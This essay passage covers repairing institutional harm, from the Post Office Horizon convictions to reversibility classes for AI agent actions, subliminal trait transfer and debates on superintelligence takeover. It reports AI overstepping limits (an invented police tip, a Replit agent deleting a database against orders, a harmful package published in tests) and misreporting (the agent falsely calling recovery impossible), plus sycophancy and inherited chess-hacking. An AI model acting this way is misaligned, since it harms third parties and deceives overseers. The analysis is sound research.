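
Harjinder Butoy ran a Post Office branch in Nottinghamshire. In 2008 a jury convicted him of stealing from the Post Office, and a judge sentenced him to 39 months in prison, of which he served about 14. The Post Office obtained a confiscation order for more than £61,000, and his father paid the last £10,000 because Butoy had nothing left. Butoy went bankrupt while in prison and stayed bankrupt for ten years. His home and business were sold at a large loss, and he told the inquiry that he had not found work since his release. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in April 2021.

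Money can roughly replace the house, the business and the lost earnings, but not the time he spent away from three very young children.

Other families suffered losses that no compensation scheme could value. Jacqueline McDonald, who had called the Post Office's helpdesk 256 times before auditors arrived, pleaded guilty on her lawyer's advice and went to prison. She was in prison on her daughter's eighteenth birthday, and her daughter died the year after McDonald's release. Janine Powell's ten-year-old daughter had to change schools and live with a family friend while her mother was in prison, and later suffered from depression. The inquiry recommended compensation for close relatives who had themselves suffered serious harm.

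The families of 13 people who died by suicide believe that Horizon's false losses caused the deaths. Williams could not make a definite finding about each death, but he regarded the connection as a real possibility and thought there might have been more such deaths. At least 59 people told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that they had considered suicide because of what happened to them, and ten of them had attempted it. Quashing a conviction after someone has died may clear their name, which can matter a great deal to their family, but it cannot help the person who was convicted.

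### Why some repairs got further than others

The table compares what each repair needed. For the health-care algorithm, it lists what a health system would need to return to the patients it had passed over.

| | Health-care algorithm | Kidney formula | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Old patient data that the corrected algorithm can score | The waiting list and old blood tests | Court files, branch accounts and claimants' own papers |
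| Finding the victims | Possible only by rescoring old patients | Easy for people on the list, hard for everyone else | Fairly easy, because the Post Office had pursued them by name |
| Who had the authority | Each health system, for its own patients | OPTN, for every transplant program | Parliament for convictions, the government and the Post Office for money |
| Main cost | Extra care | Staff time | More than £1.7 billion |

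Whether correction required money depended on what people had lost. OPTN gave back 51,061 years of waiting time without paying compensation, because candidates had lost priority in a queue that OPTN controlled. The Horizon schemes needed huge sums because the Post Office had taken people's savings and ruined their businesses.

Records mattered most where the institution demanded individual proof. OPTN required a blood test for each candidate, so 104 people at a single hospital got nothing because they lacked one. Parliament asked only for facts that a court file would normally contain, such as the charge and the date. It could be this lenient because clearing a guilty postmaster does little harm to anyone else. If OPTN had given every Black candidate the same 1.7 years, it would have moved people who had lost no time ahead of others who were just as ill. A blanket remedy therefore works best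 when giving it to the wrong person does little harm to third parties.

Unlike the courts dealing with Horizon, OPTN could also order every transplant program in the country to search its own list, so candidates did not have to discover the error or hire a lawyer. The postmasters had to do both. A central authority helps only if it is willing to admit the mistake, and the Post Office, which had controlled the evidence and brought the prosecutions, denied the problem for years.

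The postmasters knew that something had gone wrong because auditors had come to their branches and demanded money. But a patient whom an algorithm ranks too low for extra care may never learn that she had a score, so she may not know to complain. Unless the health system reruns its old decisions, her case may look like an ordinary illness that got worse.

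## Which actions of AI agents can be undone

The health-care algorithm only produced scores, which people then acted on. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks itself, so it can edit a file, send an email or pay a bill before anyone checks its work. How much of a mistake people can repair depends mostly on what the agent did outside its own memory.

### Rewinding the agent and rewinding the world

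*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is all the information the agent works from, such as its instructions, notes and search results. This is all text that the model reads, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made to anything else, and only some of those can be undone.

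Suppose an agent is organizing an indoor dinner. It has compared restaurants, drawn up a guest list and emailed the invitations when the user decides to hold an outdoor barbecue instead. The software can delete the last hour from the agent's context, and the agent will continue with no record of the dinner, but the guests will still have their invitations. Deleting the context without reversing the agent's actions can even make things worse, because an agent with no record of having paid a deposit may pay it again.

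Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the world state:

- *Idempotent* actions leave it unchanged, like reading a file. (Programmers usually use the word more broadly, for any action that has no further effect when repeated.)
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a new file reverses creating it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further step makes the result acceptable. The agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or send a correction after a mistaken email.
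- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

They prove that if a user's new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no method can avoid the need to compensate for it. If the conflict is with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but it suggests redesigning the tools, since even a better model cannot unsend an email. For example, a designer can add a way to cancel a booking, or make the agent leave its irreversible steps until last.

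The researchers also tested how an agent should respond when a user changes the instructions halfway through. The tasks included planning an event and arranging a trip, and each change contradicted something the agent had already done. They ran the tests 1,008 times with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and another model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Average quality | Completed steps discarded per run |
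|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow it, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undo everything from the earliest conflict onward | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far less. It was only modestly better than undoing nothing, and that advantage almost disappeared with the weaker model GPT-4o-mini. Zhai and colleagues simulated all the tools, so no real guest had read the email the agent was correcting.

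Another proposed measure of a task is its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. This seems a poor guide to risk. A task with nine tools for reading documents and one for wiring money scores 0.9, and it would score the same if the tenth tool sent lunch reminders instead.

### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) uses a similar scale but adds a class for actions that someone can reverse only with outside help or a lot of effort. The examples in the table are illustrations.

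| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a calendar | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
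| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Sending a customer someone else's medical file | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
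3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent replaces a supplier's bank account number with the wrong one, and the company's audit log shows the old number. The log meets the condition about records, but if only the finance manager can edit supplier accounts, the agent still can't restore the number. And if the company has since paid an invoice into the wrong account, correcting the number doesn't return the money.

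The condition about outsiders is the most useful addition. Zhai and colleagues count creating a file as reversible because the agent can delete it, but if the file was in a shared folder for a day, a coworker may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi put an action in R4 whenever it deliberately sends content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later.

The classes do not measure how bad a mistake is. Sending a customer a birthday message is a harmless R4 action, while an R2 action could cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

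### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They judged that 333 have no effect on the world. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and 31 in R1. These figures count each tool once, though agents may use some tools far more often than others.

They drafted the labels with help from AI, and then Sufi reviewed a sample of 150, leaving two undecided. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. This was a weak check, because Sufi is one of the two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. They planned a comparison among three people but did not do it, and they accept that the match rate does not measure accuracy.

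Sufi confirmed 30 of the 34 R4 labels in his sample, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The suggested policy lets an agent use R1 tools without asking first, but on Sufi's ratings, the agent should have asked about 30 of the 31.

Part of the problem is that a tool's name gives little information about the situation. Two people can agree on what a tool does and still disagree about whether an outsider might notice the change or who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi let operators adjust a tool's label for their own setup if they give a reason, and treat any unknown tool as R4. That default is sensible, though it will produce many unnecessary questions.

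### When restoring a file erases someone's work

Restoring even a complete backup can erase good work done after the backup was made. Say an agent wrongly edits a shared report at 9:00, a colleague adds a paragraph at 9:20, and at 10:00 someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the version from 8:59. This removes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with four small text files and three ways of recovering them.

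| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases their work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit, keeps theirs |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases their work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

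The results were the same for all four files. When no copy could be saved beforehand, the system treated the edit as R4 and withheld it.

The database tests had the same result. The researchers created a table, added a row to it as a later user might, and then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deleted the later user's row, but the database now matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

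Changing a single value was easier to reverse safely. The database's rollback command had no effect, because the database had already saved the change. But with a record of the old value, the researchers could run a command that restored it only if the entry still held what the agent had written. This worked when other people had edited different rows, and if someone had changed the same row, the command left the newer value alone.

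The colleague in these tests relied on what she found, just as a borrower relies on a loan that her bank later cancels to correct its own mistake. Anyone restoring an earlier state therefore has to check that the error is gone and that later legitimate work has survived.

Other supposedly simple undos failed for more technical reasons. In Git, a program that keeps the history of software projects, the documented command for undoing a saved change did not restore the markers of an unfinished merge. When a colleague had saved a later change, the same command removed the colleague's entry from the top of the history instead of the agent's. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

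Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, using made-up data on local machines. Edits always came one after another, and no outsider could see them. The tests therefore show specific ways recovery can fail, but not how often it fails in real use. Waghmare and Sufi also say they have not shown that their labels are generally correct or that using them reduces harm.

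### The cost of asking first

An agent that asks for approval before every action that someone might be unable to undo will ask often. Waghmare and Sufi estimated the frequency by applying their policy to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent would have paused 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without a pause.

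In other runs, testers had planted instructions from an imagined attacker. The researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a specific action, and their policy would have paused the agent before all 29. A simpler rule, requiring a pause before any action that changes something, would have caught 18 of them with almost the same number of pauses in ordinary runs. Catching the other 11 requires treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of information.

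Nobody had to answer the questions because these were recordings. A busy user who sees several a day might approve them all without reading, in which case the pauses would protect very little. Saving a copy beforehand is often better, for the same reason that the company with a backup of its archive did better by not checking first. But this only works for actions whose effects are limited to what the copy can restore.

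### Relative reachability

Before language models could use tools, researchers had tried to build caution about irreversible effects into an agent's objective. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. Their idea was to penalize an agent for making situations unreachable that would still have been reachable if it had done nothing:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

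Here s is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had not acted. S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The agent tries to maximize its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

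A robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. There are four possible states, since the robot can be on the left or the right and the vase can be whole or broken. If the robot waits on the left, it can still reach all four, because it could break the vase later. It receives a reward of 1 for crossing, reduced by 0.1 if it goes around the vase.

- *Straight through.* The vase breaks, and the two states with a whole vase become unreachable. The penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so the robot gets 1 − 0.5β.
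- *Around the vase.* All four states are still reachable, so there is no penalty and the robot gets 0.9.

The robot should go around whenever β is greater than 0.2.

The measure is "relative" because it compares outcomes with a baseline. If a cat was going to break the vase anyway, the vase is also broken in the baseline, so the robot is not penalized for it. Without the baseline, a robot might try to prevent every irreversible event, even a person eating lunch. In a 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step, partly so that an agent would have no reason to reverse the good effects of its own work.

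The formula works in a small grid, where a programmer can list the states, but nobody can list them all for an agent with internet access. It also gives every state the same weight, so losing a vase and losing a person's medical history could carry the same penalty. It would not count a leaked secret as a change unless the listed states recorded who knew what.

Alexander Turner and colleagues later avoided listing states by penalizing changes in an agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Work on language-model agents has mostly been more practical, judging actions one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi describe several such systems. SagaLLM attaches compensating steps to a plan. POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed one, and blocks the proposed action if it does not seem reversible enough. ACRFence keeps a record of irreversible effects, which limits what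 an agent can repeat after being restored to an earlier checkpoint, such as paying the same deposit twice.

### How few systems offer rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information such as memories, permissions and unfinished commitments from one session to the next. Of these works, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 covered forgetting and only 27 (about 6 percent) offered any form of rollback.

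Even that number overstates how much can be undone, because it combines three abilities: restoring an agent's own memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and reversing something the agent has already done in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found that the third is even rarer. They say their collection maps the field but is not a complete census, so the exact share matters less than the imbalance.

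They also criticize how researchers test agents. A benchmark typically counts a payment as correct if it completes the task, without checking whether the agent recorded why it paid or how to trace the payment later. If the agent had relied on outdated or planted information, the owner might not know which of its other actions to examine.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype meant to show users the limits of recovery. It marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and a separate program checks the screen for what changed. TaskVM cannot roll back other companies' applications, so it offers only the recovery steps those applications support. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat-based alternative and trusted it more, although both produced the same outcomes. The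 added trust is encouraging if people had been too suspicious before, but it could also make them careless.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive," but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

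One page was about a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, but the page gave no description of the killer.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. The police then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

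Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behavior. The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact." It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

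Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the tip was an R4 action because the model deliberately sent content to an outsider. A policy that never lets an agent take such actions alone would have stopped the model before it submitted the form. Anthropic's ban on destructive submissions did not stop it, perhaps because a tip does not delete or damage anything.

The tip also failed two of the three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state was known, but Anthropic had no way to remove the tip from police records, and an outside system had already received it. No detective had acted on it. If one had, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby. An apology from Anthropic would not have returned the time or erased the suspicion.

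The delay mattered even though little came of it. While the tip sat unread, Anthropic could have prevented nearly all of the possible harm with a single message. If a detective had acted on the tip, a message would no longer have been enough, and for 81 days the main safeguard against that was a spam filter. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely, but that did nothing about the tip already in Philadelphia's files.

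### A deleted database that came back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the episode in public posts as it unfolded.

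The agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups. Replit also began separating the databases its agents use during development from live ones.

The platform had recorded the earlier state and Lemkin had the authority to restore it, although the agent's account would make this an R4 action. R3 is probably the best label, because recovery required a person willing to doubt what the agent had told him.

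If Lemkin had believed the false report, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand, and anyone who later discovered the backup would have had to avoid overwriting his new entries. An agent's description of what it has destroyed is weak evidence, which is a good reason to use a separate checking program, as Yang and colleagues do. After a deletion, the owner should check the backups before concluding that anything is gone, and preferably stop other people from writing to the database in the meantime.

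Backups help less once a mistake has spread to other people's computers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In one case, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Taking the package down prevented further downloads, but the owners of those systems still had to learn what had happened and clean up their own machines.

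## Errors that remain after an AI model is corrected

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can usually replace it soon after finding a fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, turned out to flatter users. The replacement stopped the flattery, but it could not change what people had already read or what they had done because of it.

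### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Together, the signals make up the model's objective.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early view was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published three days earlier, describes the mistake more simply as too much focus on short-term feedback.

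To illustrate the effect of the weights with invented numbers, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either answer honestly or flatter her.

| Answer | Score on the main signal | Score on user ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

In this example, the flattering answer scores highest once the ratings count for more than a third of the total. Combining signals can reward the wrong answer even if each signal is useful on its own.

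OpenAI found that, besides complimenting people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company's tests before the release had mostly looked good, but none tested for sycophancy, the researchers' term for this kind of flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI measured their reaction partly by counting thumbs-up ratings, so the trial had the same weakness as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

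The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By then the fault had affected users for up to five days.

### What the rollback did not reach

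About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon kind of bad answer could have reached many of them. If a man asked on Saturday whether to quit his job that night, and he quit after the model encouraged him, the restored version might have given him better advice on Wednesday, but by then he would have needed his employer's agreement to get the job back.

ChatGPT can also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI had seen cases in which this memory made the flattery worse. Restoring the older model would not by itself remove saved memories, so a note saved that weekend about a user's "brilliant" plan might have kept influencing the older model until someone deleted it. OpenAI did not report any such case.

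OpenAI could have run some of the risky conversations through the restored model, much as a health system could rescore its old patients, and alerted users when the new answers were very different. Neither of its accounts mentions doing so. Such a review would have raised privacy problems, and an alert would not have helped someone who had already resigned, though it might have helped someone who was still deciding.

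The evidence that the update harmed people is much weaker than the evidence that it was faulty. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of behavior raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it did not find that the update had injured any particular person. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a New York Times article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling." The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that reports of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions had begun before April, but argues that the update made matters much worse.

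Plaintiffs in several lawsuits have alleged that GPT-4o's agreeableness contributed to delusions or suicides. These allegations do not establish what the April update did. Someone who had talked to the chatbot for months would also find it hard to separate the effect of those five days from that of their other conversations.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The rollback worked because every copy of the faulty model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the weights and run the model without the developer's knowledge.

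If the developer later discovers a fault, it can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, and websites can take down the old file. These steps do not change the copies that people already have. People who had downloaded the harmful software package from Anthropic's tests presumably wanted to remove it, but some owners of a faulty model may want to keep it. For example, a fraudster has good reason to keep using a model that readily helps with fraud.

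In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that nobody can control how published model weights spread. They still want governments to cautiously encourage open models, because this promotes competition and helps more people defend themselves against attacks that use AI. They concede that this policy might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

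Open weights also let people other than the developer repair a fault. A hospital that runs its own copy can retrain it, whereas ChatGPT's users had to wait for OpenAI. But once the weights are published, it is practically impossible to correct every copy.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

A fault can also spread to other models, because developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If a company had used the April version of GPT-4o to write practice conversations, a model trained on them might have learned to flatter. Rolling back GPT-4o would not have altered those conversations. The company could try to find and delete the flattering passages, but experiments on "subliminal learning" that Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues first released in 2025 suggest that this may not be enough.

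Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the basic design:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and the marks between them.
4. The researchers train a "student," usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
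5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

In one of the original experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models trained by a teacher model with a preference for owls chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

One student model had acquired a more serious trait. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it recommended killing him, although the researchers had filtered its training data to remove anything related to the trait. They warned that a model that is misaligned at any stage of development might pass the misalignment on to later versions, even if developers carefully remove the obvious signs.

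### How easily a trait spreads

In the original experiments, the effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same underlying model, but not when they came from different ones. Later studies have reached different conclusions about how fragile the effect is.

Nief and colleagues think that it depends on LoRA, a cheap method of further training. LoRA leaves a model's original table of weights W₀ alone and learns two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the model uses

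W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank r sets how much detail it can hold. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training at rank 8 adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the animal preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. At one rank, student models trained to prefer wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. Testers and users could easily miss a trait like that.

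*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the opposite about LoRA, as preferences also passed from teacher to student when all the weights were trained. The study used small models whose training histories are public, which made it possible to vary what teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often a student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and by how much in the typical successful run.

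| What teacher and student shared | Successful students | Typical increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the same design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these success rates are well above chance, so the same starting point isn't required, but most of the effect disappears without it. This may explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. That test covered three animals, while Tang and colleagues searched thousands of runs for small differences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models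 is possible if the teacher answers a broad range of questions, not only requests for numbers.

More worrying traits than a fondness for owls can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, a teacher hacked a computer chess game that it could not win otherwise, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Its students tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of teachers without this tendency.

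Both results came from teachers and students built on the same underlying model. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words or numbers at each point, which contain much more information than the finished text. The results are therefore a greater concern for a company that copies its own models this way than for one that collects chatbot answers from the web.

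### Removing an inherited fault

Filters fail because the signal can be in patterns a person would not recognize. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as they had in the originals, the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original preference. In OLMo models the share was 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers, or the prompts the teacher was answering, must matter more in those models.

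*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the effect mostly to a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. Leaving those places out of the training removed most of the effect. But to find them, a developer has to know or guess that the teacher had an unusual trait.

An inherited fault is usually repairable if someone knows about it. A developer that has kept the original model and a record of where its data came from can discard everything the faulty teacher wrote and train the student again. Retraining is expensive, but it removes the fault. Without such records, the developer has to look for the fault in the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers a method for identifying inherited traits from a student's LoRA changes, without the training data. The method would be harder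 to use if the developer had mixed the faulty data with other training data.

### When the error disables the repair

In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, an American lander that had been on Mars for six years, to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers could not send another update to correct the error.

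Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the lander to illustrate a danger he sees in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

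1. People can correct an error by trial only if someone is still able to correct things after the failure.
2. A capable enough AI system could take that ability away from everyone.
3. Failures of weaker systems may not reveal the fault beforehand.
4. Therefore, people cannot rely on trial and correction to deal with such a fault.

The conclusion is that nobody can count on a second attempt if the first fails. This is weaker than the book's title, because it leaves open whether the first attempt will fail. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Soares argued on this basis for an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

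### Whether anyone would be left to correct it

The first premise is close to a definition, but people have disputed whether it applies, because developers constantly test and fix AI systems and so seem to get thousands of tries. Yudkowsky answers that success in the small tries does not give developers a second chance at the large one, just as France in 1940 could lose many skirmishes with Germany and learn from each, but could lose the war only once.

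Another proposal is to have several superintelligent systems, so that if one goes wrong, the others can stop it and people survive. Yudkowsky replies that this moves the problem to the group, since if the whole arrangement fails, nobody can try another. He is right, but this does not show how likely the arrangement is to fail. Nuclear plants also have backup systems so that a single failure does not cause a disaster, and most plants never have a serious accident.

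*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* makes the related complaint that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely. Those successes show that people sometimes get a dangerous technology right on the first try. They are less reassuring about AI, because engineers understood reactors and rockets far better than anyone understands what goes on inside a large model.

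### Whether an AI system could take control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of the second premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he sees a good chance of AI systems "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity." He was answering *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

Christiano doubts Yudkowsky's scenario, in which one system suddenly overpowers everyone with technology nobody else has. He expects that long before then, weaker systems would either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. The first possibility is not reassuring, but the second would leave people better equipped to resist.

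Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise more directly. They agree that AI will probably become more capable without any clear limit, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system may know how to run a bank without having access to one. They would therefore concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power:

- Give each system access only to what its task requires.
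- Monitor it, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Have simpler, more reliable systems oversee the more capable ones.
- Design its tools so that people can reverse what it does.

These are good measures whether or not superintelligence is possible. They may not hold, though, because people have to keep applying them while competitors offer AI with fewer restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces and regulation to favor control, and they point out that careless makers of self-driving cars have done worse than careful ones. But they exclude military AI from their analysis and admit that an agent in charge of almost every consumer device could cause a disaster before its maker went out of business.

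Systems can also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as Anthropic's models did in the cybersecurity tests. People could still shut those models down, so this was far from a loss of control. But it is a reason not to treat capability and power as entirely separate, since hacking is a capability that gives a system access.

Two replies to Narayanan and Kapoor focus on their view that AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the one about slow adoption. A slow start would give people more time to notice trouble, but they also need to keep the power to act on it.

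### Whether smaller failures would reveal the fault

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that in every test people can survive, the system cannot kill them, while in the situation they care about, it can. A system that reasons well will detect this difference. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars shows little about whether to trust him with a billion, because he can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing.

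He also gives an example in which nobody was hiding anything. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapor that had leaked through a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. Engineers on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions.

Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical try right, but denies that they can learn nothing before it. He makes several points in support:

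- Researchers can study deception in today's systems, including how a model might behave well only to fool its makers.
- Training rewards impressive work, so it should select against systems that hide their abilities.
- Developers train AI continuously as it improves, which avoids one sudden jump from weak to strong.
- AI may speed up safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

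Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so no one would trust a system that takes orders too literally with anything important. They treat deception as an ordinary engineering problem and expect AI to improve both deception and its detection.

The robot is a weak example because its fault is visible. The GPT-4o update shows that a fault can get past a company's tests even when the model is not hiding anything. The French-speaking student shows that a fault can go unseen, since a tester who never used a woman's name would have found nothing. But both faults were survivable and people found them, as Christiano's view predicts. These two cases support the claim that tests may miss a fault, but not the claim that the most important faults will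 appear only when it is too late.

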